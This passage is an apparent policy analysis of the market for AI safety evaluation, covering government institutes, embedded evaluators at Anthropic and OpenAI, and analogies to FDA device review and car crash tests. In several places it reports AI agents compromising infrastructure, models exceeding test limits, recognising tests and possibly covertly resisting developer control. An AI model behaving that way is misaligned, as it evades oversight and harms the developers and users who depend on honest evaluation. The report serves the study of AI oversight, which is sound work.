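METR grew by at least a quarter, while Apollo seems to have stayed about the same size. Crowding out would produce this difference, but the comparison covers only one organisation in each country, and the estimate for Apollo may be out of date. The timing also fits crowding out badly, because Apollo grew fastest in the months before May 2024, while AISI was hiring its first team in the same city, and slowed later.

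Vals AI, another American company, also grew quickly in 2026, but CAISI's size probably had little to do with that growth, since government institutes don't test most of the skills Vals AI measures.

The developers' location is the most obvious confounder in this comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in or near San Francisco, so an evaluator there can meet its customers and hire their former employees. Apollo also opened an office in the city. METR would probably have grown faster than a London evaluator even if Britain had never opened AISI.

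American evaluators also deal with AISI, which gives METR money and publishes the software that METR uses. AISI tests American companies' models for free, so they can get a government test however little Congress spends on the American institute. Any effect AISI has on customers or access would therefore reach both METR and Apollo, and comparing the two countries cannot reveal it. Only competition for staff is mainly local, though AISI can sponsor visas for Americans.

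Philanthropy also differs between the two cases. METR's donors have been generous, while Apollo spent much of 2024 looking for money. Donors can also fund work that governments elsewhere need. Founders Pledge paid FAR.AI, a nonprofit in California, to develop tests of manipulation for the EU's AI Office. An earlier FAR.AI test had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade people to support mass violence when asked, and the model did so far less often after Google responded. FAR.AI's work therefore depends partly on a regulator in Brussels and not on CAISI's size.

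The size of CAISI may depend on private testers. Legislators who know that METR and Scale exist may see less reason to pay for a government laboratory, as Scale suggested. A small institute and a strong private sector would then appear together even if the institute had no effect on evaluators.

The incidents of 2026 affected both CAISI and private evaluators. Obernolte cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to give CAISI more money. METR investigated the same attack, and the resulting alarm probably helped it raise funds and encouraged companies to accept outside auditors. It is therefore hard to tell from the growth in private testing since July whether CAISI's weakness left room for it.

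A large increase in CAISI's budget would be a better test. By the think tank's figures, $84 million would pay for about 155 more people than CAISI can afford now. If the field outside government has 200 specialists and newcomers arrive slowly (s of 0.5), the calculation used for AISI implies that other employers would lose about 88 jobs. With faster entry (s of 2), they would lose about 40. The think tank's budget also sets aside roughly $7 million a year for contracts and grants, enough to pay for about 30 outside testers. Those contracts would restore only about 9 of the lost jobs in the slow case and 19 in the fast one, because the contractors would hire some of their testers from other employers in the field.

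## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators in their offices, although Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works within an AI company, ideally with access close to an employee's. Every evaluator the two companies have chosen is private.

### From a finished model to a company at work

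Outside testers usually get a finished model and a deadline. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR ran its tests through OpenAI's interface on the final model and a "railfree" version, and OpenAI updated its answers to an earlier questionnaire about risk. An embedded evaluator can also examine checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), read records of what the model did at each stage, and ask the engineers why they changed something. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in October METR proposed that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

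METR had earlier pointed out that a model can do damage while only its developer is using it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two more reasons why testing the final model isn't enough. First, the risk depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Second, models increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Someone inside the company can read records of the model's ordinary work and compare its behaviour there with its behaviour in tests.

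The attack on Hugging Face fits METR's point. OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If the agents misbehaved in 5 per cent of internal runs, they would misbehave in fewer than one in 2,000 runs with the production setup. A tester who ran that setup 500 times would then have at least a 78 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

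Outside tests also caused some of the trouble. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two external testing partners had found cases of its models exceeding the intended limits of a test. This gives a developer another reason to bring testers onto its premises, where it controls the equipment.

The companies also needed to reassure politicians and the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access". Both companies later signed the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, the same week the company announced its evaluators, over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of lost control.

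### The arrangements

OpenAI had already run a pilot. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI's offices from 21 July to 11 August, CNA reports. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the nonprofits could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

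The later agreements are larger, and most give the evaluators more freedom to publish. The table covers those announced between September and November 2026. A term marked "not traced" may still exist in a private contract.

| Company and evaluator | Access | Task | Who pays the evaluator | Publication rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with company laptops, office space, and tools like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Assess models, incidents and safety practices | METR's donors | No approval needed; Anthropic may remove narrow categories, such as customer data |
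| Anthropic and Accenture, through Faculty | Still under discussion in October | Attack models to find flaws; test safeguards and alignment | Anthropic | Still under discussion in October |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and staff | Find out whether models covertly resist control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Not traced | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
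| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, activity records and monitoring records from one training run | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR's donors | Not traced |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks; a handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |
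| OpenAI and Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training | Not traced | Will publish some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that tries to explain what happens inside models. OpenAI named all four of its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

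METR has much better terms at Anthropic than any evaluator is known to have at OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can also say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic has three levels of outside assessment, and METR is the only evaluator at the highest. SecureBio, at the lowest, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

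METR's terms seem to have improved late in the negotiations. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic said this account did not describe all of its discussions, and that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by firms it had not worked with before. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

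Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, including the parts the public can't see. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment early in 2027.

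Apollo's agreement follows the approach it had published on 30 September in its principles for embedded evaluations, which Apollo Research describes as a framework of claim-based, publicly reported assessments. Instead of giving a company a general grade, the evaluator checks particular claims about safety. Zvi lists the four that Apollo will check at OpenAI:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control;
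- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

A claim gives both sides something definite to test, but the company can influence the result by limiting the evidence. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, but it may still do so for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). By early December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, doubted that the pilot could reach a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits in public as essential, and that right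 will matter a great deal if the pilot reaches no definite finding.

### The October dismissals

Much of the value of embedding evaluators in a company comes from its employees, who know which records matter and where the safeguards are weak. OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang in October therefore worried people who wanted embedding to work. CNBC reports that Korbak and Balesni each believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI denies this, and the public evidence doesn't settle which account is right.

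Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Even a lawful dismissal could cause this fear if employees aren't sure which conversations the company allows. He also said that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, after Altman had already promised much more.

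OpenAI's agreements now regulate evaluators' conversations with its employees. Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, objected that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that evaluators could ask to speak to more people.

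Clear rules could protect employees who talk to Apollo, because nobody can accuse them of breaking policy by having an approved conversation. But an employee who has noticed something embarrassing may not want to ask permission first. All three dismissed researchers say the arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. Anthropic, by contrast, is encouraging its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

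### Why no government has a desk there

No state institute appears to hold a comparable role at either company. The closest example is AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes weekly meetings and access to internal policy documents, prototypes, and versions of models with some protections removed. The relationship was continuing, but it concerned safeguards against biological misuse and did not extend to OpenAI's training or its use of agents.

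Neither the companies nor the institutes seem to have explained why. The most likely reasons differ between the two countries. CAISI is small, and a team of six at each of the five frontier developers that signed the White House accord would take 30 people, nearly everyone its 2026 funding could pay for. AISI has the staff, but it belongs to a foreign government, and in September the White House asked American companies to hold new models back from it. A company that can't send AISI a model on time is unlikely to let British officials work alongside its training team.

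Legal risk may matter too. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the leading AI companies, and California is suing OpenAI. Such a company may fear that whatever a resident official learns will reach an enforcement agency, even if the official's institute can't punish it. METR can't fine a company, though it can publish an embarrassing report.

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. America's nuclear regulator also stations resident inspectors at power plants. These examiners and inspectors are public officials, but in AI, private evaluators have taken a role that governments usually fill. If there is any crowding out here, METR may be crowding out the state.

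The companies do want governments involved, but in other roles. Anthropic thinks pooled or government money should pay for embedded evaluation in the long run. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for institutions such as CAISI to evaluate frontier models and support a system of independent assessors. OpenAI and Anthropic also backed two California bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, according to CNBC. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that test AI companies against safety criteria, and the other creates a register of AI auditors.

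Embedding, like Apollo's earlier projects with developers, suggests that free state tests don't remove the demand for private assessment. But developers may prefer private evaluators partly because those evaluators have less power over them. A developer can refuse a nonprofit's request or end its visit, which would be much harder with an inspector who had legal authority. This demand could disappear if Congress gave CAISI the power to enter developers' premises, or grow if Congress required every developer to hire a licensed private evaluator.

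Evaluators also earn less from embedding than the amount of activity suggests. METR takes no payment from AI companies, Transluce isn't accepting any for its pilot, and Accenture is the only evaluator that a developer is known to be paying. Apollo's six people working for four months amount to two person-years, or about $470,000 at $235,000 a year. If OpenAI isn't covering that, Apollo's investors and donors are paying for OpenAI's assessment.

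### The open letter and Accenture's other business

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is an association of twelve research organisations that evaluate AI or work on related policy. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the chief executives of Transluce and Vals AI, and a member of METR's policy staff, all in a personal capacity. They set five minimum conditions:

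- evaluators should be independent of the company and keep editorial control;
- companies should embed several evaluators with different expertise;
- evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, with redactions only for a limited time;
- companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should survive them;
- evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees.

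Under the first condition, an evaluator "should not have other significant commercial business" with the company. Accenture would fail this condition on any ordinary reading. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models. Accenture also sells Cyber.AI, a security product it launched with Anthropic. If Faculty's testers reported that Claude was dangerous, they would damage a product their colleagues sell.

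Anthropic's main defence for paying Accenture directly is that the work was too important to wait for a better system. It acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, as Stanciuc (2026) also notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture's business interests don't all favour leniency, since missing a serious fault in Claude could lose it the trust of customers who buy its advice on many other products.

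The signatories have an interest in the rule against other commercial business, which would exclude Accenture and perhaps the big accounting firms, leaving more of the work to the nonprofits and small companies that some of the signatories run. Within two months, those organisations failed to meet the letter's other conditions. Transluce accepted less access than an employee has and agreed not to publish results on internal-only models, although its chief executive had signed a letter against such limits. Small evaluators seem to have little power to insist on better terms when the alternative is no access.

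The critic Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the forum's members are themselves closely tied to the AI industry through donors and shared staff. He points to Page Hedley, who runs a member organisation, Guidelight, and once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has made a similar complaint about METR's links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few hundred people, and they are a weaker conflict of interest than a contract that depends on the company's sales.

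### Who competes harder than governments?

Accenture's plans are far larger than any government's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $400 million a year between them, which is four and a half times AISI's annual budget. Tom's Guide describes the money as investment in AI safety, so much of it may go to computing, research or products rather than testers.

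The displacement formula applies to a consultancy as well as to a government. A tenth of the money would employ about 170 testers at $235,000 each. In a field of 200 specialists, METR and Apollo would then lose about 24 people if newcomers arrived slowly (s of 0.5) and 11 if they arrived quickly (s of 2). By the same method, their estimated loss to AISI was 15 and 7. But Accenture can retrain some of its own security engineers, so its field is much larger than 200, and in a field of 3,000 the loss would again be one or two people. No one is known to have moved from METR or Apollo to Accenture or Faculty.

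Consultancies may take work from evaluators before they take their staff. Jacob Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, since they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. METR could not easily send many more, because its six people at Anthropic are probably about a quarter of its technical staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that Apollo's six at OpenAI are 30 to 40 per cent of its staff. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once, to keep secrets from reaching rivals. Under that rule, every new client would need a separate team, which a consultancy can supply much faster than a nonprofit.

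This makes Accenture a competitor for work that METR and Apollo may not have the staff to do. They face a greater danger in the longer term if developers get used to evaluators who come in large numbers, accept developers' money and depend on them for other business. METR would keep its donors, but Apollo could lose the paid part of the market to a consultancy.

AI companies remain stronger competitors for people than government institutes, and embedding brings them closer to the evaluators' staff. Someone from METR who spends months at Anthropic gets to know its managers, and they see how good the person's work is. Evaluators have a published standard, AEF-1, for the conditions of independent assessments. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes its employment check for not covering recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Bak-Coleman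 gives the hypothetical example of a developer offering an evaluator four times their salary during the assessment. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may reduce the risk, depending on how long the periods last.

A developer can also try to buy an evaluator. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Zvi cites, and Goodfire turned it down. That price is more than 50 times AISI's annual budget. An acquisition would have ended Goodfire's independence at once, which no state institute could do by hiring.

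AISI has instead helped some of the evaluators that developers now want. It had earlier paid Apollo and Faculty for work and donated to METR, three of the five evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI chose. This doesn't prove that AISI's money won them their places, because it may have picked organisations that were already good. But Anthropic and OpenAI would probably not have chosen them two years later if AISI's support had weakened them.

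## Older cases: medical device review and car crash tests

Governments have tested AI models for only about three years, which may be too short for some effects on independent evaluators to appear. Two older American cases go back decades. Since 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let private organisations review applications to sell lower-risk medical devices, while its own staff review the same kinds of device. The private reviewers have hardly any work. The federal road safety agency has crash-tested new cars since about 1980, and a nonprofit funded by insurers has run its own crash tests since 1995. The nonprofit's tests have become one of the country's two car safety ratings.

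### How private device review works

To sell many lower-risk devices in the United States, a maker has to show the FDA that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The application, called a 510(k) after a section of the law, can go straight to the FDA or to a private reviewer first. According to FDA's *510(k) Third-Party Review Program* (2024), the private route works like this:

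1. The maker chooses an organisation that the FDA has recognised as a reviewer and pays it directly. The maker owes the FDA no fee.
2. The reviewer checks that the FDA allows private review of this type of device, and that its own staff have the right expertise.
3. A specialist examines the evidence by the FDA's criteria, asks the maker for anything missing, and can put questions to the FDA.
4. A second person checks the work. The reviewer then sends the FDA the application, a written review and a recommendation.
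5. The FDA has 30 days to decide. If it needs more information, it puts the file on hold, which stops the clock, and asks the reviewer.
6. The FDA tells the reviewer its decision, and the reviewer tells the maker.

The FDA excludes the riskiest class of devices from third-party review. For the rest, it considers whether the device stays in the body permanently or keeps the patient alive, how well experts understand that type of device, and whether a reviewer would need confidential information or several kinds of expertise. It also looks for signs of safety problems, and it stopped allowing third-party review of duodenoscopes, which doctors use to look into the small intestine, because of problems with cleaning them for reuse.

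Stein and colleagues propose a similar division of work for AI. But the FDA never stopped reviewing the simpler devices itself, so private reviewers have always had to compete with it.

The FDA saw conflicts of interest as a major obstacle from the start. According to MD+DI's *FDA Launches Pilot Program for Third-Party Device Review*, a reviewer could not belong to a device maker, advise one, or charge a fee that depended on its recommendation. Accenture could not have met conditions like these because of its other business with Anthropic. But the conditions also prevented reviewers with too few applications from making up the income by advising device makers.

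### Few customers

Device makers used private reviewers far less than the FDA expected. The agency judged that the reviewers in its pilot could handle as many as 1,500 applications a year, but early on they had received only three, according to MD+DI. In May 1998 the agency forecast about 140 applications a year, shared among some 35 reviewers (FDA 1998). By the end of that October, the agency had received 32 since the pilot began, according to The Gray Sheet's *510(k) third-party review program*.

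In MD+DI's *HIMA, FDA Converge on Third-Party Reviews*, an FDA official gave the same number, 32, for a single year. She said about 1,200 applications a year were eligible, a quarter of the total. Private reviewers therefore received at most 2.7 per cent of eligible applications, or about half that if the 32 came in over two years.

Numbers are higher now but still below the 1998 forecast. The table combines a count by In Compliance Magazine with figures from FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026). US federal fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year.

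| Fiscal years | Applications through private reviewers | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2022 | 406 | 81 |
| 2023 | 77 | 77 |
| 2024 | 68 | 68 |
| 2025 | 67 | 67 |
| 2026, first half | 43 | 86, if the second half is the same |

The consultancy Booz Allen calculated for the FDA that private reviewers handled an average of 2 per cent of all 510(k) applications from 2018 to 2020, according to the FDA's *MDUFA IV Independent Assessment Final Report*. The total includes applications that were not eligible for private review. If a quarter were still eligible, as in the late 1990s, private reviewers handled about 8 per cent of eligible applications.

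The market could not support many reviewers. The FDA accredited 14 after Congress made the programme permanent in 1997, according to Rudolph and Stigi's *FDA's Third-Party Programs* (2005). By January 2018 seven remained, and only one had completed at least five applications, according to FDAnews' *FDA Reports Underused Third Party Review Program for 510(k)s* (2018). The FDA now lists nine, but two of them received 204 of the 212 applications in fiscal years 2023 to 2025.

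### Why makers went to the FDA

In an informal survey during the pilot, MD+DI found three explanations for the low use: few devices were eligible, private reviewers cost money, and makers doubted that the reviews were reliable.

The FDA's performance reports give reviewers' times but not their prices, so it is unclear how the two routes compare on cost. The choice is simple to describe, however. Suppose a private reviewer charges P, the FDA charges F, and each day by which a decision comes sooner is worth v to the maker. Hiring the private reviewer saves the maker money only if

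v × (days saved) > P − F

Congress introduced user fees for device reviews in October 2002. Until then F was zero, so private reviewers charged for something the FDA did for free, and their only advantage was speed. The FDA official quoted in MD+DI said that private reviews took 57 days on average, against 105 days for other eligible applications. A maker would therefore have gained from a private review if the fee was less than the value of selling the device 48 days earlier. The true time saving may have been smaller, if makers sent their simplest applications to private reviewers.

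The FDA then reduced this advantage by improving its own service. It reported that its fiscal 1999 review times for 510(k) applications were the lowest in nearly a decade. The previous year, it had exempted some well-understood, low-risk products from review. Both changes helped manufacturers, but the exemptions took away the kind of product that private reviewers could most easily handle.

Two decades later, the private route appears to have been slower. The table uses Booz Allen's figures, and its last column gives the FDA's target for average time, which may differ from the actual average.

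| Fiscal year | Files that the FDA put on hold | Average days by the private route | FDA's goal for other applications, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 57% | 170 | 124 |
| 2019 | 44% | 158 | 120 |
| 2020 | 35% | 185 | 116 |

In 2018 the private route took 46 days longer than the FDA's goal for direct applications. For the average maker, P would have had to be lower than F by 46 days' worth of sales. The gap was 69 days in 2020. Private reviewers receive only lower-risk devices, which should be quicker to review, so a comparison of similar devices might show an even larger gap.

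Some private reviews are fast, despite the average. In 2025, a quarter of applications by the private route received a decision within 65 days, and half within 116. A maker with a complete application for a simple device could therefore still gain by hiring a private reviewer, which may explain why the programme has a few dozen regular users.

### Doing the work twice

The FDA often repeated the private reviewer's work. In a 2018 plan, it admitted that it had done so routinely for many types of device, and that this had kept the programme from fulfilling its purpose. Hunt (2018) wrote in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Try Again*, a post on a law firm's blog, that the agency was conceding what the blog's readers already knew.

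The FDA had some good reasons for rechecking private reviews. Until 2017 the law fixed the list of eligible devices, which included some complex devices and left out some simple ones. Private reviewers couldn't see the FDA's confidential records on earlier devices, and they lacked the training, mentoring and tailored forms that its own staff had. In its 2018 plan, the FDA promised them better training and forms. It proposed to repeat all of a new reviewer's early work, then only occasional samples once the reviewer had proved reliable. It aimed for at least 85 per cent of privately reviewed applications to need no substantive second review by September 2021.

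Holds, which Booz Allen associates with second reviews, fell from 57 per cent of files in 2018 to 35 per cent in 2020. But in 2025 at least a quarter of the files with a final decision had spent time on hold, so the FDA was probably still short of its goal. A hold does not always mean a complete second review, and the faults were often small. The FDA audited 78 files from 2019 and found that its staff had sent back 23 of them with 127 objections in total, many of which reviewers could settle with a clearer explanation.

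The FDA's final decisions suggest that private reviewers were usually right. In the late 1990s the FDA agreed with all 32 of their recommendations. Between October 2022 and March 2026 it ruled on equivalence in 212 privately reviewed applications and agreed with the reviewer in 203, or 96 per cent. This rate overstates how good the first reviews were, because the FDA made some of these decisions only after the reviewer had supplied missing information.

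Private reviewers recommended approval for all 233 applications that the FDA closed in those three and a half years, including those that makers withdrew. They may have dealt with bad applications earlier, by getting the maker to fix the problem or give up. But the FDA can't easily distinguish a reviewer who does this from one who recommends approving whatever its customers send. Since the maker chooses and pays the reviewer, the FDA has a reason to check the application again. This second check causes delays, which make the reviewer less attractive to other makers.

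The FDA also has little financial reason to promote private review. It receives no fee for a privately reviewed application but still has to make the decision, and it sometimes has to do the whole review.

### What failed to raise demand

Under the user fees of 2002, a maker that hired a private reviewer no longer had to pay the FDA, and a later pilot increased the number of eligible devices by more than 300 per cent. Private reviewers still had only 2 per cent of applications in 2018 to 2020, which suggests that neither price nor eligibility was the main problem. Holds declined after 2018, but reviewers received fewer applications in 2025 than the average for 2018 to 2022. These changes may have helped somewhat, and the higher number in early 2026 could be a delayed effect, but none of them led to a large increase in private review.

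The more likely explanation is that private reviewers offered the same service as the FDA. The FDA asked them for reviews equivalent to its own, so the more closely they matched its work, the less a device maker gained from choosing them. Device makers also still needed the FDA's decision, and a private reviewer could only make a recommendation.

Private review grew quickly when the government bought it directly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA hired one outside organisation to review more than 100 requests for emergency authorisation of diagnostic tests, which is more work than all the recognised 510(k) reviewers together usually get in a year. The FDA did not choose one of those reviewers, so their years of accreditation had not given them an advantage in winning the contract.

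The device programme fits the definition of crowding out fairly well. If the FDA had stopped reviewing eligible devices itself in the late 1990s, 14 accredited reviewers would have shared about 1,200 applications a year, or about 86 each. But private reviewers have customers only because the law requires makers to apply, so the state created their market as well as taking most of it. Makers may also have been better off with a public reviewer they trusted. The main losses were that the FDA had fewer staff hours for complex devices and few experienced private reviewers to turn to when it needed help.

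A draft of the FDA's commitments to industry for 2028 to 2032 still includes the objective of "eliminating routine re-review," more than 30 years after the pilot began.

### Two crash-test programmes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crash-tests cars for two purposes. *Department of Transportation Crash Tests*, a 1995 audit by GAO, the agency that examines federal programmes for Congress, explains that one set of tests checks whether cars meet minimum safety standards under a 1966 law. The other, the New Car Assessment Program, compares cars to help buyers.

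By 2005 the New Car Assessment Program had three tests, according to GAO's *Vehicle Safety*: a full frontal crash, an angled side crash and a rollover test. Each year NHTSA chose new cars that it expected to sell well or that had a changed structure or better safety equipment. It rated each car from one to five stars and published the results.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, introduced an offset frontal test in 1995, according to Edmunds' *Sorting Out the Vehicle Safety Testing Programs*. A full frontal test spreads the impact across the whole width of the car's front and is especially hard on the seat belts and airbags. An offset test concentrates the impact on part of the front, so the structure crumples further into the space where people sit, and the test gives a better indication of lower-leg injuries. A car that did well in one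 test could do badly in the other.

IIHS grades cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and publishes a yearly list of the safest. Stars from one tester and grades from another may confuse buyers, but Edmunds reports agreement that more testing programmes are better than fewer.

IIHS therefore added something that the federal programme still lacked ten years later. GAO found in 2005 that IIHS and the public programmes in Australia, Europe and Japan used different frontal and side crashes from NHTSA's, and that some of them ran tests that NHTSA did not, such as tests of how badly a car injures pedestrians. In *GAO Report Confirms That Government Crash Test Program Is Out of Date*, Claybrook (2005), president of the consumer group Public Citizen, complained that the federal tests had fallen behind, though she credited the programme with having been a huge advance when it began. A state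 tester can lead a field at first and later leave gaps, which an outsider with its own money can fill without waiting for the state.

It is harder to say whether the federal tests limited IIHS's testing. IIHS might have run full frontal tests if NHTSA had not already been doing so for about 15 years. If so, the government crowded out one kind of private test, but car buyers lost nothing, and insurers paid for a test that nobody else in the country offered.

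### How carmakers responded

Carmakers don't need a good rating to sell a car, so the ratings can work only by influencing buyers or embarrassing companies. The best evidence that they work is indirect. GAO's *Highway Safety*, a summary of the 1995 audit, reports that the probability of serious injury had declined since NHTSA began its tests and that cars sold in the United States had become more crashworthy.

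But crash scores could improve for other reasons, including the compulsory safety standards. GAO also warned that two cars might not keep the same ranking if NHTSA tested them again, and that the trend in scores did not show that differences in test results matched what happened in real collisions. Scores improved before IIHS's offset test could have had much influence on car design, so the improvement is evidence about government testing and not about what the nonprofit added.

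*Safety Ratings*, from the American motoring association AAA, argues that rating programmes, including the federal and IIHS ones, have done more than government regulation to improve car safety. This is an informed judgement, but it doesn't separate the effect of the federal ratings from that of the IIHS ratings.

Neither source shows how much safer cars became because of a second tester. The case that IIHS contributed is based on what it measured, since a carmaker can't improve its offset crash score by designing only for full frontal crashes.

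NHTSA says it now also assesses technology that helps drivers avoid crashes, and that it publishes its test procedures. A second tester can use these procedures to avoid repeating the same work.

### What differed

| | Private device reviewers | Insurers' crash tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The maker of the device | Car insurers |
| The state's own work | The FDA makes the decision and often repeats the review | NHTSA runs and publishes separate tests |
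| What the outsider measures | The same things as the FDA, by the FDA's criteria | Crashes that the federal programme did not test |
| The maker's permission | Necessary, because the maker supplies the evidence | Unnecessary once the car is on sale |
| Result | About 2 per cent of applications in 2018 to 2020 | Ratings alongside the government's since 1995 |

Because the cases differ in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. But the device programme's history gives some clues, because the FDA changed a few conditions while the others stayed the same.

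A device maker can compare a private reviewer with the FDA and choose the better deal. IIHS does not depend on the companies whose products it tests, so a free government test takes no customers from it. The insurers that fund IIHS also have a direct interest in accurate results, because safer cars mean smaller claims and lower repair bills. METR is closer to IIHS, though its donors don't save money when a model is safer. Apollo and Irregular sell to developers, so they are more like the device reviewers. But private device review remained rare even after the FDA's 2002 fees made it relatively cheaper, so a price advantage alone is unlikely to protect an evaluator.

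By repeating private reviewers' work, the FDA wasted effort, delayed the result and showed device makers that a private opinion did not count for much. NHTSA has no such power over IIHS, which publishes its grades without anyone's approval. AI evaluators are better placed than device reviewers, because no developer needs a state institute's clearance to release a model in Britain or the United States. That could change if a government introduced licences and sent evaluators' reports to AISI or CAISI for a final decision. Evaluators would then depend on how far the institute trusted them, and a cautious institute might repeat their tests for years, as the FDA did.

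The most important condition is probably that private evaluators offer something new. The FDA removed several obstacles to private review but never asked for a different kind of review, and demand stayed low. IIHS's offset test resembles the private test of a different risk that the developer kept in the earlier example. An evaluator that only runs AISI's tests on AISI's software would be more like a private device reviewer, however good its staff.

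A government can copy a successful test, so offering something new does not protect an independent evaluator forever. The public would still benefit, and IIHS could recover because insurers would keep funding its next test. A company that mainly sells one kind of test would find it harder to recover.

A car tester such as the IIHS can buy a new model from a dealer, so the carmaker can't prevent an embarrassing result by refusing to cooperate. A private device reviewer sees the evidence only if the maker hires it. Outsiders who want to test an unreleased AI model also need the developer's consent. AI evaluators can therefore have the IIHS's kind of independence mainly after release, when anyone can pay to use a model.

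Testing after release is also less useful for AI than for cars. A poor crash rating can steer buyers away from a car before most of its eventual owners have bought it, but an AI model may reach many millions of users within days. An insurer-funded evaluator could pay for its own tests and choose what to publish, but it would still need the developer to give it access to the model before launch.
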